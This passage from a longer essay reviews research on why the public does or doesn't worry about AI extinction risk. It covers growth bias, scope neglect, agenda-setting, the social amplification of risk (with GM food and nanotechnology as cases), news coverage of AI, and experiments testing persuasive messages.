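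There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to AI. First, the mistake depends a good deal on how the growth is presented. People do much better when the same growth appears as a falling series, such as the amount of land per person instead of the number of people. A quarter of Timmers and Wagenaar's students answered correctly in that format. Second, real-world growth usually levels off. The experimenters told people to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but nobody can promise this about AI, so a person who expects progress to slow down is not necessarily making a mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that growth bias makes scenarios of runaway AI feel unrealistic to the public. That is plausible, but the epidemic experiments don't test it. A direct test would check whether people who are better at judging growth worry more about AI.

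### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People's feelings about a risk don't grow in proportion to the number of people threatened, so a risk to everyone on Earth may not feel far worse than a risk to one city, even though it should. In the best-known demonstration, from the early 1990s, a team led by the economist William Desvousges asked Americans how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. Some read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

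Kahneman argued that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and decide how much to offer based on that image, which the number of birds barely changes.

The study has a flaw, though. As the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out, participants also read that the birds at stake made up much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the population, so anyone who cared more about the species' survival than about individual birds had good reason to give similar answers. Exxon also funded the research while it faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and it stood to gain if surveys of this kind looked worthless as a measure of damage. Neither point rules out the effect in general. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) found that people have trouble telling millions from billions in government budgets, and that smaller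 units help.

Coleman and colleagues tried to correct the error for extinction. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely the death of all humanity this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This comparison cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it made no reliable difference when people then had to divide resources between preventing extinction and things like healthcare and education. On a scale from -3 to +3, where higher scores favour preventing extinction, the averages were 0.54 without the comparison and 0.64 with it.

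### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was bigger, because humanity could recover if some people survived but would lose its entire future if everyone died. But he believed most people would see a bigger difference between the first two.

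Schubert and colleagues tested his guess with catastrophes that kill nobody, 80% of people or 100%. They asked participants to rank the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and total extinction last, as most did, then said which step was worse, from nobody to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Choosing the step to 100% means treating extinction as uniquely bad. Different groups read different versions:

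| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

*Share who judged extinction uniquely bad.*

The researchers conclude that people concentrate on the victims and forget about the future. The zebra version supports the claim about victims, because people presumably feel less for dying zebras and so pay more attention to the species. The sterility version also supports it in the British sample, but in the American sample the effect was too small to rule out chance. The reminder supports the claim about the future, since it only told people that humanity would have a future if anyone survived. Among people who had made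 extinction risk their main cause, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. However, only 28 of them answered the basic question, and the result may only show that people with this view choose this cause.

Calling the majority's answer a failure of imagination goes too far. Philosophers disagree about whether the loss of people who would otherwise have been born is a harm, and someone who counts only the dead is right to find the loss of the first 80% worse than the loss of the last 20%. The last version in the table also assumes a wonderful future, which nobody can promise. People may not need to find extinction *uniquely* bad before they act, since eight billion deaths seem like reason enough. In a separate survey by the same team, Americans averaged 6 out of 7 on how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented.

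Some people don't object to human extinction. In that survey, 78% of participants called it bad. In later surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 66% to 70% called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and the rest called it neither good nor bad. Yudkowsky's remark about people who shrug at the end of the species seems to describe a sizeable minority.

### Competition between worries

People might understand a risk but be too worried about other things to worry about it. In 2006, the psychologist Elke Weber used the idea of a "finite pool of worry" to explain why climate change frightened so few people. On this theory, when people worry more about one danger they worry less about others, so a campaign about AI has to compete with their worries about war, rent and illness.

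The Covid pandemic was an unusually good test of whether people have a finite pool of worry, since it gave almost everyone a large new worry at about the same time. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed a panel of British residents about climate change in April 2019 and surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020. Their concern about the climate barely changed, whereas it should have dropped sharply if the pool were finite. They even rated climate change as a bigger threat than Covid.

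That counts against the theory, at least in its simple form, but doesn't quite refute it. Climate change had been in the news for decades, and people may hold on to an old worry more firmly than a new one. The survey also asked people directly about the climate, so it couldn't show whether they thought about it much at other times. Even if worry isn't limited, time and attention are, so a person who is equally worried about ten things can't write to her representative about all of them in the same week.

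### What insiders see

Weber's article also noted that people who learn about a danger from a description often react less strongly than people who have experienced it. With AI, almost everybody except the people who build the most advanced systems learns about the danger from descriptions.

In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) contrast a mid-career manager with a data scientist at the AI company Anthropic. The manager uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails. She finds it handy but sometimes disappointing, and doesn't understand the excitement. The data scientist watches AI improve all day and spends evenings and weekends discussing it with people who do the same. Staff at the big laboratories also use new models weeks before the public does and see early data on future ones months ahead, so outsiders often have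 no way to check their warnings about what is coming.

This suggests that insiders and ordinary users disagree because they are judging different AI systems. But even if they agreed about what today's AI can do, they might still expect very different things from it in a few years.

In that case they would be extrapolating differently, roughly as the experiments on growth would predict. That still wouldn't be enough to conclude that the public is simply underestimating an exponential, because employees who have seen next year's model are working from later data. They also chose to join an AI company, benefit if it succeeds, and hear the same forecasts from their colleagues every day, any of which could raise their expectations.

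Being close to the technology does not reliably make people afraid of it either. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed large surveys in which American AI experts were far more optimistic than the public. The experts expected AI to do more, and many expected good results. Ordinary Americans were wary, although most had never seen an unreleased model.

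### People who can imagine it already

Most people now say, when asked, that AI could threaten humanity, though some may never have considered the question before. So a failure to imagine the risk can't fully explain why most of them do so little about it.

Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern for extinction in general, in surveys from 2022 to 2024. When they asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, and 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce it. When another American sample ranked reducing the risk against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The median American thought extinction would have to be 30% likely to deserve first place, about six times the median estimate of how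 likely it was.

The researchers also tried teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. After 10 to 15 minutes of training, most participants could do the calculation. But they gave extinction no higher priority than untrained people did, and their median estimate of its probability was lower, at 5% instead of 12%. The researchers suggest that these priorities may be fairly fixed, or that participants couldn't transfer the method to a new subject. They acknowledge that they did not closely examine another possibility, that people think those who are sick or poor now have the first claim on help. People who think this may give extinction a low priority even if they can imagine it well.

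## How news coverage raises or lowers concern about a risk

Most people learn about new technologies from the news, or from someone who saw the news, so journalists have some influence over whether people think about a new risk at all.

Researchers call this influence agenda-setting. According to the theory, news coverage affects which issues people consider important more than it affects their opinions about those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press is often unsuccessful at telling people what to think but very good at telling them what to think about.

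In the best-known early test, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 American presidential election. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also collected coverage from the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks that supplied nearly all of the town's political news, and sorted it by subject. The issues that got the most coverage were the ones voters named most often. The correlation was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

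These figures are less impressive than they look because the paper's tables list only five named issues, and a near-perfect correlation is much easier to get with five points than with fifty. The researchers also pooled all the voters, so the result doesn't show that any individual voter's priorities matched the news they had seen.

Cause and effect are harder to establish. The news may have shaped voters' priorities, but editors may also have been following their readers, or both may have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw replied that voters had almost no other way to follow a national campaign, and that journalists and their audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy. None of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill, so they were unlikely to be copying its voters. This is a reasonable case against the idea that editors were following their readers. It is a weaker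 case against the idea that both were reacting to the same events, because a voter whose son might be drafted had reason to care about Vietnam regardless of the news coverage.

### Experiments with the news

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, tested the effect of news coverage by editing the news themselves. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch, on four consecutive days, what looked like the previous evening's network broadcast. One group's broadcasts included a total of 18 minutes of added stories about weaknesses in American defence. A control group saw no stories about defence. The first group ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems before the broadcasts and second a day after the last one. The control group's ranking of defence stayed about the same.

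In a second experiment, extra stories about pollution moved it from fifth place to second, but extra stories about inflation had no effect. Participants already rated inflation 18.5 out of 20 for importance, so there was little room for it to rise. People also notice prices for themselves, and news may matter more for problems they can't see. When rating the president, viewers also gave more weight to a problem if it had been prominent in the broadcasts.

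Each group had only 13 to 15 people, so the size of these shifts is very uncertain, and nobody checked whether they lasted. In a much larger experiment outside the laboratory, described in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. The articles led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts about those policy areas over a week, equal to about 62.7% of a normal day's volume. This raised the week's discussion by roughly 9%, which is a lot for a handful of articles. According to the Harvard Gazette, three outlets were enough to produce the effect, and the balance of opinion in the posts could move by several percentage points.

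That last result may not contradict Cohen, because posts can shift when different people speak up, even if no one changes their mind. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, measured readers' views directly. They worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and compared people who read true stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity with people who read false ones. The stories had a large effect on readers' factual knowledge but about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term.

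A newspaper that covers a new technology can probably get its readers to learn about it and discuss it. But a few articles are unlikely to change which policies readers support.

### From an event to a public reaction

Agenda-setting doesn't explain why some risks get so much coverage. In 1988 Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed a broader framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause an uproar, while people stay calm about dangers such as smoking or radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The paper calls a rise in the public response "amplification" and a fall "attenuation".

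The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a published finding. Most people don't experience it directly, so they learn about it from scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaign groups, friends and colleagues, which the framework calls stations. Each station keeps parts of the message it receives, drops others, and passes on a new version. This filtering can start with the experts. When the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the pesticide EDB in 1984, Americans were anxious about contaminated food and water. The agency concentrated on those two sources of exposure, although it knew that people also breathed in a significant amount of EDB from leaded petrol. As a result, the public heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from air.

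Kasperson and colleagues expected the public's response to news of a risk to depend on how much information there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. News about nuclear power, for example, might bring a mushroom cloud to mind. Heavy coverage can frighten people even if it is balanced, because it keeps reminding them of the danger.

People who hear about an event then judge what it implies about the future, which is its signal value in the framework. A train crash can kill many people without causing wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may cause far more concern if people conclude that nobody there has the technology under control.

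Finally, the response to an event has effects too, which can spread to people and companies that had nothing to do with the event. When bacteria contaminated a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, Switzerland ordered 200 tons of it to be burned. French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, fell by more than 25%. Reactions can also increase the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

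The obvious objection is that the framework fits any outcome, since researchers can attribute panic to stations amplifying the risk and a lack of panic to stations attenuating it. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that its power to predict public reactions "must await the test of time". Kasperson (2012) still described it as a conceptual framework 24 years later, in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*.

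Defenders of the social amplification of risk framework reply that it is meant to organise research, and that its parts can be tested separately. Renn and others did this in 1992 with 128 hazard events, and found that public reactions were more closely related to the number of people exposed than to the harm done. In other tests, people passed messages along a chain, as in the game of telephone. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which a message about a controversial topic made the risk sound greater as people passed it on. In their own experiment, balanced messages became more negative, especially about dreaded subjects, and showing people the original text again didn't correct this.

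The reply is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to predict which technology will cause an uproar. The word "amplification" is also ambiguous. *It was Titanic*, an essay from the James Hutton Institute in Scotland, asks whether the word means that coverage is out of proportion to a risk or that the risk itself has grown. The 1988 paper rejects the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, but it is hard to call a reaction amplified without some idea of how large it should have been.

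### Genetically modified food

British shoppers had few objections to GM food at first. From 1996, two supermarket chains sold clearly labelled tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well.

Several events then changed how people saw GM food. In March 1996 ministers who had long insisted that British beef was safe announced that BSE had probably infected people. That autumn GM soya began to arrive from the United States mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't avoid it. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weaker immune systems. His institute suspended him, and early the next year more than twenty scientists publicly took his side. The Royal Society reviewed the work and judged it flawed, but by then newspapers were covering the dispute widely.

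Nearly every person or organisation that passed on the message about genetically modified (GM) crops made it stronger. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the crops, and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food". Prince Charles wrote in 1998 that genetic modification took humanity into territory that belonged to God. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, which reassured some customers but may have led others to think something was wrong. The secondary effects lasted for years. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004 and introduced strict labelling rules, and the United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization.

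All this happened without a confirmed injury to anyone who had eaten the food. The reaction could still be reasonable, because people also objected to having no choice and to a few companies controlling seeds. But the technology alone can't explain it, since Americans were eating the same soya with little protest.

The framework describes this case well. Coverage was heavy, experts disagreed in public, and the story was dramatic, with a ready-made monster. After BSE, people also read official reassurance as a bad sign. Many scientists and officials concluded that nanotechnology would be the next technology to provoke this kind of controversy.

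### Nanotechnology and the grey goo

Nanotechnology had a disaster scenario long before it had many products. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected them to bring enormous benefits, but he also calculated that if one machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be over 68 billion after ten hours. Given enough material, they would outweigh the Earth within two days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

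The idea reached a wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed dangers that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials. He proposed giving up some lines of research. In Michael Crichton's bestselling 2002 novel *Prey*, a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a factory in the Nevada desert, reproduces and hunts people. Meanwhile, ETC Group, a small campaign group that had fought GM crops, was calling for a moratorium on new nanomaterials.

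In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, and several connected him with grey goo. He wrote in 2004 that he had never used the phrase. So the newspapers had attached the most frightening available image to a fairly general worry, much as Kasperson and colleagues would expect.

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no sign that self-replicating machines were possible in the foreseeable future. The academies were more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes, whose effects on the body were poorly understood, and recommended safety tests and caution about releasing them into the environment. The report shifted official attention from a hypothetical catastrophe to a problem that toxicologists could study.

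Meanwhile, Drexler was losing an argument about whether his machines could exist. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that an assembler would need "fingers" to handle atoms, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without them. In their final exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children. Drexler himself played down grey goo in 2004. He and Chris Phoenix argued that an accident was unlikely because manufacturers would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves, though somebody might still build them on purpose.

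News coverage of nanotechnology was thin. Alison Anderson and colleagues found only a few hundred articles on it in British national newspapers in the 15 months from April 2003, at the height of the grey goo stories. Sharon Friedman and Brenda Egolf found only a few hundred on its health and environmental risks in a decade of American and British reporting. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) review earlier research which found that the coverage was mostly positive and that scientists had a prominent voice in it.

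### Why the controversy never came

GM food caused a furious public fight without a disaster, so the lack of one doesn't fully explain why nanotechnology caused so little public alarm. Nanotechnology also had a few events that could have set off a scare. In 2006, around a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles, and the story faded. Two years later, researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes acted like asbestos in the abdomens of mice, which alarmed specialists more than the public.

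A second explanation is that institutions kept the public calm. Officials who remembered the GM dispute commissioned an inquiry early, paid for safety research and talked to the public. This may have reassured journalists and campaigners, but it can't have reassured most of the public directly, because so few people had heard of nanotechnology. It also doesn't explain why the American public stayed just as calm, since presumably few Americans knew of the Royal Society's report.

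It may matter more that nanotechnology gave campaigners little to oppose. GM food was one recognisable thing that people ate every day, and campaigners could name the companies behind it. The term "nanotechnology" covered sunscreen, stain-resistant trousers, tennis racquets and computer chips, and campaigners could hardly ask people to boycott them all at once. Surveys found that people were wary of nanotechnology in food, but food companies rarely advertised using it.

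Scientists' rejection of grey goo may also have helped reduce concern. This fits poorly with the amplification framework, under which a public dispute between well-known experts should have raised concern. One could answer that hardly anyone outside the field reads *Chemical & Engineering News*, but critics of the framework object to this kind of after-the-fact fix.

The public may also have been right not to worry. Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler of the kind Drexler described. The risks of nanoparticles have so far turned out to depend on the material and how people are exposed to it, and regulators have mostly dealt with them through ordinary chemical and food law. In 2022, for example, few people noticed when the EU banned the food additive titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles, because its scientists couldn't rule out damage to DNA.

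The public's calm about grey goo, at least, looks justified in hindsight. But most people knew too little about nanotechnology to have weighed the evidence, and would probably have been just as calm if the danger had been real. The best explanation for their calm seems to be that nanotechnology's products were scattered and there was no serious harm, though a single case can't settle the matter.

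### What journalists report about AI

AI gets far more coverage than nanotechnology ever did. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles about AI in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*. The number rose from about 2016, dipped after 2019, and surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) contains the largest recent count of risks reported in the news. It covers 31,252 English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model identified the articles that reported harm or possible harm and sorted the harms into seven types. About 40% of the articles mentioned at least one of these harms.

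The most common subjects were social, economic and environmental harms, such as inequality, and deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. The emphasis in America depended on an outlet's politics:

| Type of risk | All US outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
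| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

*Share of US articles reporting negative impacts that mentioned each type. An article could mention several. Moderate outlets make up the rest of the first column. Source: Allaham and colleagues.*

Outlets often used the same category for opposite complaints. In the discrimination category, for example, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour. If this continues, readers on both sides could become equally worried about AI and still want different laws.

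A further 20.0% of these American articles mentioned failures or dangerous capabilities of AI systems. This category is too broad to measure attention to existential risk, because it covers everything from unreliable chatbots to human extinction. In the examples Allaham and colleagues give, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that didn't work properly. Over-reliance on AI and the loss of human control over decisions received the least attention of any type, at 9.3% of articles across the six countries. The sample also left out most articles behind paywalls, so it is weak evidence of what subscribers to the leading newspapers read.

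A smaller study by Vicsek and colleagues covers those three American dailies shortly before ChatGPT's release. Coders read 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of them and drawbacks in 37%. By far the most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Someone who relied on these papers in early 2022 would have had little reason to think of AI as a potential catastrophe.

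Other studies focus less on risk than on the general picture of the technology. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that found less hype than critics had assumed, but a recurring idea that AI's advance was inevitable. That idea could weaken concern even when the coverage is critical, since people may see little point in opposing something they think nobody can stop. But not everyone treated AI's advance as inevitable. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, along with interviews with 57 AI professionals, and identified three main debates. One centred on whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The other two were about how developers create AI and whether it is more like a tool or a mind.

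### Who gets quoted

Technology companies supply many of the people quoted about AI. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that industry provided a third of the sources in British coverage in 2018, six times as many as government. The imbalance seems even greater in the *New York Times*, where 67% of the people quoted in reporting on AI worked in the commercial technology industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*. Zai and colleagues found that scientists were prominent alongside business in Swiss, German, British and American outlets from late 2020 to late 2022. Most of that coverage concerned progress and economic effects, and ethics was underrepresented.

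The tone of news articles varies greatly with the sources they cite. Of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 cited someone from a company, 35 cited a politician or official, and eight cited an activist. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake.

Company sources may make coverage positive, but an article's subject could explain both its sources and its tone. A reporter writing about a new product will quote its maker and describe what the product can do, while a reporter covering a scandal will look for critics. Industry sources don't always reassure readers, though. Some of the best-known warnings about AI have come from the executives who build it, and a newspaper that quotes them may spread alarm.

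These studies are too old to explain the mass concern of 2026. Even the newest rely on articles from 2024 or earlier, so they leave out the burst of coverage in September 2026. They show only what journalists told readers in the years before it.

### Social media and video

The amplification framework dates from a time when a few editors decided what most people saw, which is much less true now. The Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report* found that more Americans got news from social media and video platforms than from television. On those platforms, software ranks posts largely by how likely people are to watch, click or reply, and any user can share a story with their own comment.

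Platforms that show people more of what they click on probably favour alarming messages. The website Upworthy used to show randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story, and Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed thousands of these tests. Each additional negative word in a headline raised the rate of clicks by about 2%. The chain experiments found that messages also tend to become more negative as people retell them, and a link to the original article may not help much if people ignore it. But platforms can also lower concern about a risk, because a user who never clicks on stories about AI will probably see fewer of them.

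People who warn about AI can use long videos to reach a large audience without first convincing an editor. In July 2025 the nonprofit 80,000 Hours released a half-hour YouTube film about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which advanced AI escapes human control, and it drew millions of views. A film of that length can explain a chain of events that would not fit in a short news item. The number of views is a poor measure of the film's effect on concern, though, because many of the people who chose to watch it were probably worried already.

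## Which messages change people's minds about AI risk

A film about AI can draw millions of views without changing anyone's mind, so researchers have to test messages by showing them to people and asking what they think afterwards. Campaigners and academics have done this with AI risk for about ten years. Their results differ a good deal, partly because the studies test different messages and measure different outcomes.

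### How to test a message

In a pre-post study, researchers ask people the same questions before and after a message, often without a comparison group. Suppose 500 people rate their worry about AI at 5.6 out of 10 on average before reading an alarming article and 6.4 afterward. The measured rise would be 0.8, but some people may have given higher ratings because they had just spent ten minutes thinking about AI, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

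A survey experiment partly solves this problem by randomly assigning people different texts. If another 500 people read an article about gardening and their average still rose from 5.6 to 5.9, the alarming article accounts for only 0.5 points of the rise. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except what they read. If people chose their own article, those who were already worried would probably pick the alarming one.

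Experiments have weaknesses too. A participant who has just read about killer machines can guess the purpose of the study more easily than one who has read about gardening. Neither design, as researchers normally use it, shows whether the change lasts or whether anyone acts on it. In nearly all the studies of AI messages, participants answered the last question within an hour of the message.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds gives even weaker evidence. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then reported that their concern had increased. This doesn't show how concerned they were beforehand, and polite people who have just read a warning tend to say that it worked.

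### Early tests

One of the first tests used readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), people who read essays about AI risk became more concerned by an average of 0.5 points on a 10-point scale. These readers liked long essays, and 70% of them said they had finished theirs.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for public awareness of extinction risks, tested ordinary news items instead. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch people, in groups of 50, and showed each group one article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 it repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. Concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It rose most after items from *The Economist* and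 CNN, and least after a Fox News video.

Both rounds measured people's views before and after reading, without a comparison group, so they can't show how much of the rise came from the articles. The ranking of the outlets is also unreliable, because only 50 people read each item. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 11 percentage points after people read an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and by about 4 after they read another essay in the same magazine, so the outlet can't fully explain the size of the rise.

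Before showing people any material, the Existential Risk Observatory also asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction. About 7% mentioned AI in the first round and 12% in the second, though these figures aren't strictly comparable because the first round included Dutch people and the second didn't. The share has reached 34% in the observatory's latest survey. The people who mentioned AI must have got the idea from something other than the observatory's material, presumably news and conversation.

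Short written arguments have done less well. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%.

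In the first poll, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and only seven raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A warning that works on its own may therefore fail in a real debate, where opponents respond.

The researchers also included a dummy argument, which claimed that AI might threaten humanity but then explained only that it could contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. So people may rate a message as compelling without changing their beliefs.

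The least effective argument was that experts take the risk seriously. One reader of the results suggested a simple reason. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and the median participant already put the risk at 11%, so some people may have revised their estimate towards the lower number. (Whether people believe experts at all is a separate question.)

### An evening at Harvard

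The longest message in any of these studies was a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

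About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and six went down. Newcomers moved the most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
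|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

*One further person had heard nothing before. Source: Kestin and Soares.*

Presumably, people who already knew the arguments had little left to learn. The fall among experts reflects only two people, so it is almost meaningless.

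The audience was unusual in that 93% already agreed, before Soares spoke, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, Soares co-wrote the paper evaluating his own attempt to persuade the audience, and people who disliked the talk may have left without answering again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limitations.

One finding raises doubt about whether the change lasts. Attendees who had heard a lot about the subject arrived with about the same estimates of the risk as those who had heard only a little. If hearing the case for danger raised people's estimates permanently, the well-informed should have started higher. The effect may wear off, or newcomers may come to an event with that title only if they are already worried. A follow-up survey a few months later would help settle the question.

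### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to warnings about extinction because they think the warnings attract too much attention. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that people should attend to the harm AI already does instead of "end-of-humanity hype". An editorial in *Nature* that year, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, likewise called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive. On this view, concern about a hypothetical catastrophe takes time away from dealing with biased algorithms, disinformation and fake pornography, and AI companies benefit because it distracts people from what their products do now. Others replied, as in the essay *Attention on existential risk from AI*, that the two concerns can coexist.

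*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

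Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The only evidence that they distract from present harms came from the second experiment, in which readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and the effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest.

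The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence. The experiments found no consistent distraction, but they don't rule out a small one. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the paper as support for its claim that one worry about AI usually adds to another. Only the first experiment clearly supports that claim, and the third didn't confirm it. The results fit about as well with the idea that worries don't affect each other, and so does the finding that a British panel stayed concerned about the climate through the pandemic.

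It is less clear that the experiments answer Hanna and Bender, whose complaint was largely about research, policy and corporate influence. A person can rate two dangers highly on a questionnaire, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the more careful claim that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. That seems right for the public, but surveys of the public can't settle whether it also holds when legislators and funders set budgets and agendas.

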